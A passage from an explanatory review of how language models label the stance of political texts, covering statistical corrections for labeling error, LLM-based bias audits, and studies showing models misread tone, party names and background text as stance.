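The two-category version is risky for stance because "other texts" mixes opposition with neutrality. In the first batch q₀ was 0.586, but that value depended on how many of the other texts were neutral. If the analyst uses it on the second batch, which has more opposing texts, the formula puts support at 13.5% instead of 20%. Keeping all three labels avoids this error but requires more hand-labeled texts to estimate all the rates.

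The error rates must be estimated from a hand-labeled sample, and uncertainty about them carries over into the corrected total. Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies this uncertainty. In the example, the divisor is 0.49, and a five-point error in q₀ changes the corrected share of favor by about seven points. With 200 randomly chosen hand-labeled texts, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about 13 points on the share of favor, however many texts the model labels. Counting the favor texts among those 200 gives a margin of 6 points, so the analyst would do better to ignore the labels of a model this inaccurate.

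Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They had seven models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is still useful when the hand-labeled texts are older than the texts of interest, or when someone picked them to include enough of every label. Counting the labels in such a sample would give the wrong shares, but the error rates measured on it may still apply.

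#### Methods that use a random sample

When people can label a random sample of the texts under study, a more direct approach is to combine those labels with the model's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with a small sample and no assumptions about how the model works. To estimate an average, the method takes the model's average over all the texts and adds the average of the human label minus the model label in the sample. If favor counts as 1, against as −1 and neutral as 0, the model's average in the first example is 0.285. In a large enough random sample, the human average is about 0.285 lower than the model's, so the corrected estimate is close to the true value of zero.

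A poor model can make this estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by tuning how much weight the model's labels get, down to zero. In the example with 200 hand-labeled texts and a model that gets 57% of the texts right, net support would have a margin of error of 10.7 points from the human labels alone and 11.3 points from the original method. The best weight, about 0.46, gives a modest improvement to 9.2 points, which is about the margin that 270 human labels would give on their own.

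Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, extends the idea to regression, for instance to ask whether women write more supportive texts than men. It has four steps:

1. Choose texts for people to label at random, with a known probability for each text.
2. Train a statistical model on those texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information.
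3. Use its prediction as the label for every text. For the texts that people labeled, also add the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability of selection.
4. Run the analysis on these adjusted labels.

Suppose people label one text in ten, and the language model predicts 1 (favor) for one of those texts but the human label is 0. The text's adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1, or −9. That value is meaningless for a single text, but it offsets the predictions of 1 for nine similar texts that nobody checked. The result is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because the analyst controls how texts enter the sample.

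Egami and colleagues tested the method on datasets that included a misinformation task with 500 texts. The language model, flan-ul2, labeled 77.6% of the texts correctly. The share of misinformation estimated from its raw labels was off by 9.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had no measurable bias, and its interval contained the true share 96.2% of the time. An estimate from the human labels alone was also unbiased, but adding the model's labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

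Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for stance in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* They used 2,300 news headlines, labeled as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral toward the claim that global warming is a serious concern, to test whether headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree. According to the human labels, they were less likely to agree. GPT-4o's labels indicated the opposite, and in 100 trials the confidence intervals based on them never contained the right answer. This happened even though GPT-4o agreed with people better on these headlines than on the paper's politeness and political bias tasks.

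Gligorić and colleagues corrected the estimate with about 500 human labels. They asked GPT-4o how confident it was in each answer, used this to predict where it was likely to be wrong, and had people label more of those texts. When calculating the estimate, they gave less weight to texts that were more likely to be selected. The intervals were designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time and did so in 96% of trials. They were also about as narrow as intervals from 1,000 human labels without the model.

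#### What correction can't fix

A corrected estimate can still be too uncertain to answer the question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) replicated 37 labeling tasks, including stance tasks, with 18 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, checking whether each difference was statistically significant and in which direction. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, though some of these disagreements were close to the significance threshold. Correction methods like the ones above reduced false findings to the expected level, but they also increased, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real differences that the analysis missed.

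The methods also make different assumptions about how the hand-labeled texts resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the two sets have different mixes of labels, while the method based on error rates doesn't. But that method assumes that the model makes each mistake equally often in both sets, which is doubtful for stance whenever the target, period or style of the texts changes. For example, error rates measured on tweets about Clinton shouldn't be used to correct a total for Trump.

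All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If annotators read too much into ambiguous texts, the corrected totals will include the stances they invented. A correction also doesn't change individual labels, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular author opposes a particular policy.

### When a language model does the audit

Researchers who study the political bias of language models often have the models write about political issues and then measure which side the texts take. There are usually too many texts for people to read, so another language model labels them, and its errors become part of the measured bias.

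Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about a policy, with 300 in support, 300 opposed and 400 neutral. If the labeling model has the error rates from the first table, the audit will show 56.0% support and 27.5% opposition, which looks like a strong bias even though the writing model is evenhanded. The audit can also show too little bias, because a labeling model that shares the writing model's leaning might label slanted texts as neutral.

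In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models write about 212 political issues and used one of them, Llama-3.1 70B, to label the stance of the responses. They checked its labels on 500 responses that two of the researchers had labeled by hand, using five degrees of stance and a category for refusals. Its macro-F1 was 0.77, or 0.88 when "only pro" was merged with "mostly pro" and "only con" with "mostly con". These scores are probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of 13 models and 8 prompts on the same 500 responses.

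Llama-3.1 almost never confused pro with con, so the audit probably got the direction of strong biases right. It's less certain that neutral texts were correctly separated from mildly slanted ones. The audit counts a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses take the same stance, so a few misclassified neutral responses could change the result when the share is close to half. The 500 hand-labeled responses are too few to check this for individual issues, since spreading them evenly over 212 issues would leave two or three for each.

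*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) used gpt-4o-mini to label other models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and to label the sentiment of their texts about 290 public figures. Several of the tested models came from OpenAI, which also makes gpt-4o-mini. Rozado combined these results with a count of phrases typical of Democratic or Republican members of Congress and a set of political orientation tests, neither of which needs such labels. All four methods placed the chatbots left of center on average, so the labeling model can't be the only source of that finding. Its labels could still have affected the measured size of the bias and the ranking of the models, because half of the combined score depends on them.

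Rankings are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting every model's results with the same error rates can itself bias a comparison if the labeling model makes different mistakes on different models' texts. This could easily happen in a political audit if, for example, one model hedges its opinions and another states them bluntly. The bias is largest when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, so a more accurate labeling model reduces it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, GPT-5.4 had a q₁ of 0.87 and a q₀ of 0.97 on a simple question of similarity, measured on 164 hand-labeled pairs. The correction still assumed that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs in the study. An auditor can check this assumption by having people label a random sample of each model's texts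 and calculating the error rates separately for each model.

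## Mistaking the tone of a text for a stance

A table of labels shows which mistakes a model makes but not why. One suspected cause is tone. To infer stance from tone, a reader has to notice that the wording is hostile or warm, identify what it is aimed at, and work out how that thing relates to the target. A model that relies on the correlation between sentiment and stance skips the last two steps and treats the hostility or warmth as the text's stance toward the target the user asked about.

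A model that infers stance from tone alone can miss what determines the stance. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out that a message mourning civilian deaths might express support for Palestine or sorrow for Israeli hostages, and its tone is negative either way.

### When tone is a good guide

Inferring stance from tone often gives the right answer, especially when people praise or attack the target directly. Xu, Liu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection*, found that P-Stance tweets against a candidate are mostly negative and tweets in favor are mostly positive, a correlation they call strong. However, they used a language model to label the tone, and if a tweet's stance influenced its tone label, the correlation would look stronger than it is.

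The SemEval tweets, whose tone people labeled, are much less orderly. The table is calculated from Li and colleagues' percentages for all six targets.

| Tone | Share of all tweets | Favor | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Neutral | 6% | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Negative | 62% | 21% | 55% | 25% |

Even the positive tweets are more often against the target than for it. A model that inferred stance from tone alone would label 47% of the tweets correctly, slightly fewer than a model that always answered "against".

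*Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) measured the association between sentiment and stance in SemEval data and got a Cramér's V of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pooling the targets hides relationships that run in opposite directions, so the survey goes too far when it takes this result as a strong indication that sentiment and stance are independent. Most of the tweets on atheism are against it, but about 60% use positive language, presumably because religious people write warmly about God. Tone therefore predicts stance quite well for this target, with positive language indicating opposition to atheism.

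Mohammad and colleagues simulated a system that identifies sentiment perfectly and used it to predict stance. For Hillary Clinton, its F1 was 62.2, compared with 36.8 for always guessing the more common stance. For the claim that climate change is a real concern, its F1 was 34.3, compared with 42.1 for the same guessing strategy. People who agree with that claim are worried, so what they write sounds negative.

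Whether the opinion was about the target mattered even more. The simulated reader's average F1 was 61.0 on tweets with an opinion about the target, but 30.0 on tweets with an opinion about something else, barely better than the 28.6 for guessing. Tweets of the second kind make up about 27% of tweets against a target but only 5% of tweets in favor, so the shortcut is riskiest when reading opponents who write about something else.

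Some kinds of writing hardly express stance through tone. *Did AI get more negative recently?*, a 2022 study of scientific papers, compared a stance model's predictions with those of several sentiment tools and found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.27. A sentence like "we identify limitations in existing works" is a criticism, but a tool trained on tweets and reviews may classify it as neutral.

### Insults aimed at someone else

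Li and colleagues print a P-Stance tweet that tells Democrats to "put a sock in it", calls their attacks coordinated and stupid, and predicts that they can't win with "hollow attempts to bash #Trump". The target is Donald Trump and the gold label is "favor", but the model answered "against". Its rationale quotes "stupid attacks" and "hollow attempts to bash #Trump" as derogatory terms that indicate a critical perspective.

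Both phrases are derogatory, but the rationale leaves out who is doing the attacking. The author is insulting Trump's critics, which if anything defends him. An opponent of Trump might also tell Democrats that their attacks are hollow. But this author compares those attacks to "your #Kavanaugh symphony", a dig at the campaign against Trump's Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, which makes favor a fair inference.

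In a similar case, the target is Joe Biden and the tweet asks whether any Republican isn't "as dumb as dirt". The model again answered "against", and its rationale cites "the mention of Joe Biden", although the tweet as printed doesn't mention him. The gold label, "favor", also goes beyond the text, since a Bernie Sanders supporter could have written the same tweet. But P-Stance has no neutral label, and nothing in the tweet suggests opposition to Biden.

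The third case is a newspaper comment from VAST with the target "homosexual". The commenter opens with the claim that the Bible reveals to Christians the meaning of sex and marriage, and continues, "And herein lies the problem." The commenter argues that anyone who consults an ancient "holy" book about sexuality or science will be in constant conflict with social progress and reality, and ends by asserting that there is no secular opposition to homosexuality. The gold label is "favor", but the model answered "against".

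This time the model describes the comment well in its rationale. It identifies the criticism of the holy book and even infers a negative view of people who oppose homosexuality on religious grounds, but then concludes that "the tone of the sentence is against homosexuality". In the Trump case the model apparently never settled what the insults were aimed at, whereas here it identified what was being criticized and still transferred the criticism to the target, homosexuality.

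The Bible case may have an explanation other than tone. The comment's opening sentence seems to be a quotation that the commenter is answering. It expresses a traditional Christian view, which the model may have attributed to the commenter. A model's rationale also may not reflect how it reached its label. Li and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the bias, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

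### Recall by tone

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues sorted each dataset by tone and compared the recall for each stance label within a tone group with the recall for that label overall. Recall shifted toward favor in positive texts and toward against in negative ones. They also calculated RStd, the spread of recall across the labels, for each tone group. These are the results with a plain prompt:

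| Dataset | Model | Positive texts | Neutral texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.37 | 25.22 | 26.80 |
| SemEval-2016 | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 22.20 | 23.65 | 7.56 |
| P-Stance | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 33.79 | 23.48 | 13.88 |
| P-Stance | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 33.32 | 19.98 | 16.77 |
| VAST | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.33 | 19.75 | 30.03 |
| VAST | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 30.19 | 5.79 | 14.63 |

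RStd is highest for positive texts in five of the six rows. Because P-Stance has only two labels, its RStd values imply that GPT-3.5-Turbo's recalls for favor and against differed by about 68 points on positive tweets and 28 points on negative ones. The shift on positive tweets was toward favor, so the model could have recognized at most 32% of the positive-sounding tweets that were against a candidate.

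That is a striking failure, but it depends on which tweets count as positive. GPT-4 labeled the tone of the P-Stance and VAST texts in response to a one-line question, and Li and colleagues report no human check of those labels. The main worry is that GPT-4 may have labeled some sarcastic praise as positive. The SemEval annotators had a separate option for sarcasm and ridicule, which Mohammad and colleagues then merged with negative language, but GPT-4 had no such option. If many of the "positive" tweets against a candidate are in fact sarcastic, the low recall would mostly show that GPT-3.5-Turbo misses sarcasm, and would be weaker evidence of how it handles sincerely friendly tweets that oppose someone.

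On SemEval, with human tone labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo's RStd was nearly the same for positive and negative tweets. LLaMA-2's still differed by almost 15 points. (Equal RStds don't rule out an effect of tone, since RStd ignores the direction of a lean.)

Recall can also vary with tone because tone is sometimes good evidence of stance. If most negative tweets about a candidate are against that candidate, "against" is a sensible guess for an ambiguous negative tweet. A careful reader who guessed this way would also do worse on tweets whose tone doesn't match their stance. To show that a model relies on tone too much, researchers need texts in which tone doesn't help predict stance, or a human standard for how much tone should count.

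### Solving a dataset without the target

Before chat models, researchers worried that classifiers were ignoring the target. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) trained BERT, a small language model, to predict stance from the tweet alone. Their main test used WT–WT, a dataset of tweets about five company mergers. Tweets are labelled "support" if they indicate that the merger will go ahead, "refute" if they indicate that it won't, and otherwise "comment" or "unrelated".

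On healthcare mergers that it hadn't seen in training, the target-blind model had an average F1 of 72.0, the same as a version that also saw the target. Human experts scored 73.6. On SemEval, the target-blind model labeled 70.8% of the tweets correctly, compared with 73.8% for the version with the target and 57.2% for always choosing the most common label.

This was possible because only 2% of the WT–WT tweets, and none of the SemEval tweets, were paired with more than one target. The classifier could learn that "block", which appears in 22% of the tweets that refute a merger, usually means "refute". It could also use tone. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), tweets that supported a merger averaged 0.24 and tweets that refuted one averaged 0.66. Unless Kaushal and colleagues accidentally swapped these figures, the usual link between positive tone and support is reversed in WT–WT,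 and a classifier trained on it would learn that a negative tone means support.

A chat model that gets only a prompt hasn't been trained on WT–WT's patterns, so it would have to have learned its shortcut from other data. The result is therefore a warning about the datasets more than about chat models. A high score on these datasets doesn't prove that a model has identified how the text relates to the target.

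To remove the shortcuts, Kaushal and colleagues added a negated version of each merger as a target. A tweet that supports the merger refutes the negated version, and vice versa. They also paired tweets with mergers that the tweets don't discuss and labeled these pairs "unrelated". On the new dataset, the F1 of the model that didn't see the target fell to about 26, close to the 22 for random guessing, while the model that saw the target scored 51.

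The negated twins are an elegant test because negating the target reverses the correct stance while the text and its tone stay the same. A model that judges stance by tone must get one of the two wrong. But some of the drop from 72 to 51 may come from difficulty with negation itself.

### Tests on newer models

A more direct test would change a text's tone but keep its stance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Modeling Human-Like Cognition for Stance Detection*, where they delete emotional words as part of testing a correction method on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

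In *Debiasing Large Language Models in Thai Political Stance Detection via Counterfactual Calibration*, Sermsri and Panboonyuen (2025) collected 90 tweets about each of three Thai politicians, divided equally among the stance and sentiment categories so that tone wouldn't predict stance. Three native speakers labeled the tweets. Bias-SSC, the average RStd over the three tone groups, was 21.7 for GPT-4 and 16.5 for LLaMA-3 with a chain-of-thought prompt.

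Part of that is unrelated to tone, because the models' overall RStds were already 15.2 and 11.8. Sorting the tweets by tone would raise these to roughly 16 and 13 by chance alone, if each combination of stance and tone has 30 tweets. Tone may account for the remaining few points, but 270 tweets are too few to be sure. The dataset also excludes sarcasm, where tone is most misleading, and both model families date from 2023 and 2024.

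*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) uses human judgment as the standard for a related task, labeling the ideology of news articles. Experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labeled the study's 9,830 articles left, center or right. Chatterjee used Llama-3.3-70B to score each article's sentiment toward its topics, then estimated how much that sentiment affected the labels given by the experts and by language models.

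Across 1,424 articles, Chatterjee compared fairly negative treatment of Trump (the 25th percentile) with fairly positive treatment (the 75th). On a scale from 0 (left) to 2 (right), the more positive treatment moved the experts' labels 0.135 to the right, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It moved GPT-4o-mini's labels by 0.255 and Llama's by 0.316. Additional training on labeled articles reduced the effect on GPT-4o-mini's labels to 0.158.

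The untrained models gave sentiment about twice as much weight as the experts did. But this was sentiment toward a particular topic, so the models may have correctly identified the target of the tone and given it too much weight. Llama's figure may also be inflated because Llama supplied the sentiment scores. Since Chatterjee didn't rewrite any articles, something else that accompanies positive coverage of Trump could explain part of the effect.

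Matching tone to the right object may be harder in smaller languages. *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, cites an earlier finding that models had trouble matching sentiments to the right aspects in Latvian. It reports the same pattern of weaker performance for stance detection.

The best evidence on a current model is indirect. In the Chinese conversations that Li, Ning and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 rarely confused favor with against. The Trump, Biden and Bible cases all involve this confusion, so GPT-5.6 probably makes it much less often than the models of 2023 and 2024, unless insults aimed at third parties are rare in those conversations. Tone could still explain some of the stances it gave to neutral messages, since an irritated message that takes no side is easy to mistake for opposition. The published error counts don't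 separate these messages by tone.

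## Inferring a stance from party names, group identity and background material

A model can read a text's tone correctly and still invent its stance by association. It links a word in the text, such as a party name, to a political camp, then assigns that camp's usual view of the target to the text. The word "prochoice" may have had this effect in the circumcision tweet.

The belief about the camp is often correct, which makes the error hard to notice. But a correct belief about a party rests on its other statements, and the question is about this one. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

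odds after reading the text = odds from the party name × likelihood ratio of the text

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely an opponent of the target is to write the text than a supporter is. Suppose that when a party takes a side on immigration, it is against it 80% of the time. The party name alone then gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "against". If a statement is so vague that both sides are equally likely to write it, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. "Against" is still a good guess, but it is based entirely on the party name, so the text's own stance is neutral.

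### The same statement under four party names

People use party names as a shortcut too. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), ten coders each labeled 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had removed the real party names and randomly added one of four others, or none. For example, the "We" in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens". The coders then judged whether each statement was positive or negative toward immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear.

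The Greens' name made coders more likely to choose "positive", and the name of the radical-right Freedom Party made them more likely to choose "negative". (The abstract gives the opposite direction for the Freedom Party effect, apparently by mistake.) The names of the more centrist Social Democrats and People's Party had no detectable effect.

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. A model can label a statement repeatedly without its earlier answers affecting later ones, so they gave each model every statement five times, once with each party name and once with none. They ran everything ten times at the lowest randomness setting and kept the majority label. The table shows how much each name changed the share of each label, in percentage points. The row for the People's Party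 and the neutral figure for the Freedom Party are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Party name added | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The same 200 statements were attributed to each of the four parties, so the true difference between them is zero. In the models' labels, net support for immigration was 57.9 points higher for the Greens than for the Freedom Party.

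Among statements that GPT-4o labeled neutral when no party was named, adding the Social Democrats' name changed 18% of the labels to positive and none to negative. Human labels also moved away from neutral, but about equally in both directions, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency. The names also made the models more certain. When a statement already seemed negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models labeled it negative nearly 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

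When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, the effects remained about as large. Labels for the Greens and the Social Democrats even became somewhat more positive.

These results could have come from a general bias against the Freedom Party rather than an association between the party and immigration. To find out how much the topic mattered, Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same names to 200 other statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases. Most were about less divisive issues, on which nobody would expect a particular party to take a particular side. The party names made no systematic difference to how the models labeled these statements. A general bias against the Freedom Party should have led to harsher labels here too, so association is the better explanation. The test is less informative about GPT-4o, which gave too few positive labels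 for the standard analysis.

### Whether models are more easily swayed than people

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence language models more than they influence human coders. That may be right, but the comparison depends heavily on the statistical model. In the human experiment, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points, compared with 13.9 points for language models, which would make people seem more easily influenced. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), also gives a figure of 45.6 points for language models, based on the same 4,000 labels as the 13.9 figure. That is about twice the effect on people.

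The lower figure is an average over all the statements, including many so clear that no party name would change their label. The analysis behind the higher figure gives each statement its own baseline, then calculates the effect for a statement in the middle of the range. According to the published coefficients, such a statement has a 77% chance of a neutral label and a 14% chance of a positive one without a party name. With the Greens' name, the chance of a positive label rises to 60%. The higher figure, 45.6 points, therefore applies to ambiguous statements, whose labels a party name can change most easily.

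The human figure of 22 points also comes from an analysis with a baseline for each statement, so 45.6 is the better comparison, though still an imperfect one. This kind of analysis measures an effect relative to the unexplained variation in the labels, and labels vary more among ten people than within one model. The same shift caused by a party name can therefore look larger in the models only because their answers are more consistent.

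A direct comparison of label shares has a different problem, because it includes differences between models and people that the party name didn't cause. With the Freedom Party's name attached, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about 25 percentage points more likely than people to answer "negative", but both were already more negative than people when no party was named.

The evidence that only the models reacted to centrist parties is strong for the Social Democrats but weak for the People's Party. When each statement has its own baseline, the coefficient for the People's Party is −0.37 for the models and −0.09 for people, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20. The difference could easily be due to chance.

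### When a party name is fair context

A party name can help a reader understand a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This probably means helping immigrants if a left-wing party says it and restricting immigration if a right-wing party does. They argue that a model's use of the party name isn't necessarily a problem if the model's associations with the party are correct, though researchers can't easily find out what those associations are.

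Whether using the party name to infer a stance is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone studying how voters understood a speech should include the party, because the voters knew who was speaking. Someone comparing parties, or checking whether a party has changed its position, should hide it. Otherwise the model's expectations about the party influence the labels and are then reported as a finding. An accuracy test on real manifestos may not reveal this, because parties mostly say what people expect of them. The errors will be concentrated in statements that break with the party line, which are the ones a study of change needs.

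Hiding the party name makes no sense when it is part of what the author is saying. If the target is the Greens and a tweet says "Proud to have voted Green again", the name is evidence of the stance.

In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify posts from a political forum as left or right. Adding a profile of each author, which a language model had written from the author's other posts, raised accuracy by between 17.5 and 38.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Grok-2, from 35.5% to 74.0%.

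However, the gold label was the political side that the author had declared on the forum. If a conservative agreed with a liberal about one policy, the correct answer for that post was still "right". The profile also included a guess at the author's political leaning, which a model could repeat. The gains show that people's other posts reveal their politics, but they are little evidence of what the post itself expresses. Without profiles, all seven models scored below 50% on a choice between two sides, which suggests that they often chose neither, and that may have been the appropriate response for many posts.

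An author's history can still be fair evidence about a text when it clarifies what the words mean. Sucu and colleagues mention a post that responds to another tax cut for the rich with "just what we needed!" If the author has spent years complaining about inequality, the post is almost certainly sarcastic, and a reader who knows that history can find the stance in the words themselves.

### Dialect and reading difficulty

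A text can point to a social group without naming one. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) examined two such signals, dialect and reading difficulty. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. For each target and label, they subtracted a model's recall on the other texts from its recall on one group's texts. A result of −0.40 for "against" means the model recognized opposition 40 percentage points less often in that group's texts.

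The dialect comparison used P-Stance tweets, 339 that an automatic classifier identified as African American English and 339 in Standard American English. The average gap, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.09 for Mistral. With three candidates and two labels, each combination has only about 56 tweets per dialect, so chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. The abstract presents a link between African American English and opposition to Trump as a significant stereotype, but the results section describes "very little bias" and reports that link only in FLAN-T5, where it was weak.

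Reading difficulty had a larger effect. Dubreuil and colleagues measured it in posts from a debate website and in tweets about Biden and Trump, using a formula based on sentence and word length. The average gap ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon.

| Target | Main pattern | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | Opposition recognized less often in easy texts, by up to 40 points | Mistral, FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5; weaker in Falcon |
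| Barack Obama | Difficult texts more often labeled favor | Mistral, FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5; reversed in Falcon |
| Gay rights | Difficult texts more often labeled against | GPT-3.5, Llama |
| Joe Biden | Opposition recognized less often in very difficult texts | All five, especially FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 |
| Abortion | Little difference | |

No single stereotype of the educated writer explains these patterns. Difficult writing is associated with the conservative position on marijuana and gay rights, but also with support for two Democrats. Falcon linked easy writing to support for Obama, Biden and Trump alike, which looks more like a quirk of the model than a stereotype about any group.

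It is also unclear whether reading difficulty caused the gaps, because the easy and difficult texts may have differed in other ways. Easy posts on a debate site may include more short replies that make little sense without the previous post, and a model could misread those regardless of what it associates with simple language. The samples are also small, with only about 180 posts against marijuana divided among four levels of difficulty. Although the prompt allowed only "favor" and "against", Mistral and Llama failed to pick either for about two-thirds of the tweets about Biden and Trump. A much better test would be to rewrite the same post in simpler or more complex language and check whether the label changes.

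Some newer models link group identities to political views. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had eight models agree or disagree with the propositions of the Political Compass Test, without a persona and then with one. Economic answers were scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −0.81 without a persona and about −0.20 when told to answer as a white person. Llama 4 Scout's economic score was the same for every ethnicity. But answering as a member of a group nearly requires generalizing about that group, and a model that does so might still judge a text's stance by its words when given one to read.

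### Adding background text

Sometimes the user supplies the misleading association by adding background information to the prompt. Adding it is reasonable, since a tweet about a man with three homes who rants about the rich makes sense only to a reader who knows about Bernie Sanders's houses. Earlier researchers had also found that Wikipedia extracts helped small models trained to use them.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested the idea on eight language models and 12 targets, drawn from P-Stance, SemEval (five targets), and a set of tweets about COVID-19 measures and the US health official Anthony Fauci. All tweets about a given target came with the same background text, introduced as information that "can be helpful". The table shows each model's accuracy without background and, in parentheses, the change in points when they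 added a Wikipedia extract.

| Model | COVID-19 | P-Stance | SemEval-2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.4 (−12.4) | 77.4 (−12.6) | 63.4 (−2.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 (−0.2) | 81.7 (−5.3) | 68.9 (−5.7) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 (−6.4) | 65.4 (−9.2) | 45.7 (−2.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 (−3.4) | 74.3 (−1.4) | 58.7 (−0.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5 (−3.2) | 81.7 (−1.8) | 71.7 (−2.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 (−3.2) | 84.3 (−0.8) | 70.1 (−0.9) |
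| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 (−9.1) | 80.9 (−3.8) | 74.1 (−2.5) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.4 (−7.5) | 83.6 (−7.3) | 71.8 (−1.7) |

Accuracy fell in all 24 cases. With summaries from a web search instead of Wikipedia, it fell in 22.

Wikipedia extracts also lowered macro-F1 for every model on the COVID-19 and SemEval tweets, by up to 14.9 points. On P-Stance, macro-F1 rose for four of the eight models, in one case by 12.1 points, probably because of how invalid answers were scored. With two labels of similar size, macro-F1 should be close to accuracy, but Qwen2.5-14B had an accuracy of 81.7% and a macro-F1 of only 54.2, almost exactly two-thirds as much. This would happen if invalid answers such as "neutral" counted as a third label with an F1 of zero. Background that stopped a model from giving a few invalid answers could then raise its macro-F1 sharply even if it labeled more tweets wrongly, so accuracy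 is the safer measure here.

#### Following the stance of the background

To explain the losses, Nguyen and Kim asked four of the models what stance and sentiment the background text had. They then compared how often each model gave that same answer for the tweets with and without the background. On average, predictions moved toward the background's stance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and toward its sentiment in 10 of 12. (These are counts of combinations. They don't mean that a model followed the background on 11 tweets out of 12.)

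When a prediction did switch to the background's stance, the new label was wrong more often than right. This can happen even if the background isn't especially misleading. Most of the tweets that a fairly accurate model doesn't label "favor" really aren't in favor, so switching an arbitrary selection of them to "favor" adds more errors than it fixes. The selection is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, because a text that is the same for every tweet can only help explain a tweet's references and can't indicate which side the tweeter is on.

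Nguyen and Kim also asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite the Wikipedia extracts to favor or oppose the target without changing the facts. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on P-Stance fell by 18.0 points with the opposing version and by 2.4 points with the favorable one. If the rewriting preserved the facts, most of that difference came from the slant.

#### Reasoning and training

Background material still lowered performance in most cases with chain-of-thought prompting, even though the prompts told the models not to adopt its stance automatically. Telling models to ignore party names wasn't enough either. The largest average loss in macro-F1 was 16.7 points when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning without solved examples, and 9.5 points when they included them.

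Fine-tuning, which means further training on labeled examples, worked better. Nguyen and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on tweets with background. Before training, background reduced accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. After three passes through the data, the average drop was 0.4 points or less, depending on how many weights they trained. In the version with more trained weights, background lowered accuracy in 25 of 48 comparisons, about half, as expected if it had no effect. The models had apparently learned to ignore the background but not to benefit from it.

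Background could still help if it is used more selectively. A general article about Sanders may do little to explain a given tweet, while one sentence about his houses could make its meaning clear. MPVStance, a correction method discussed later, includes retrieval.

### Other people's messages

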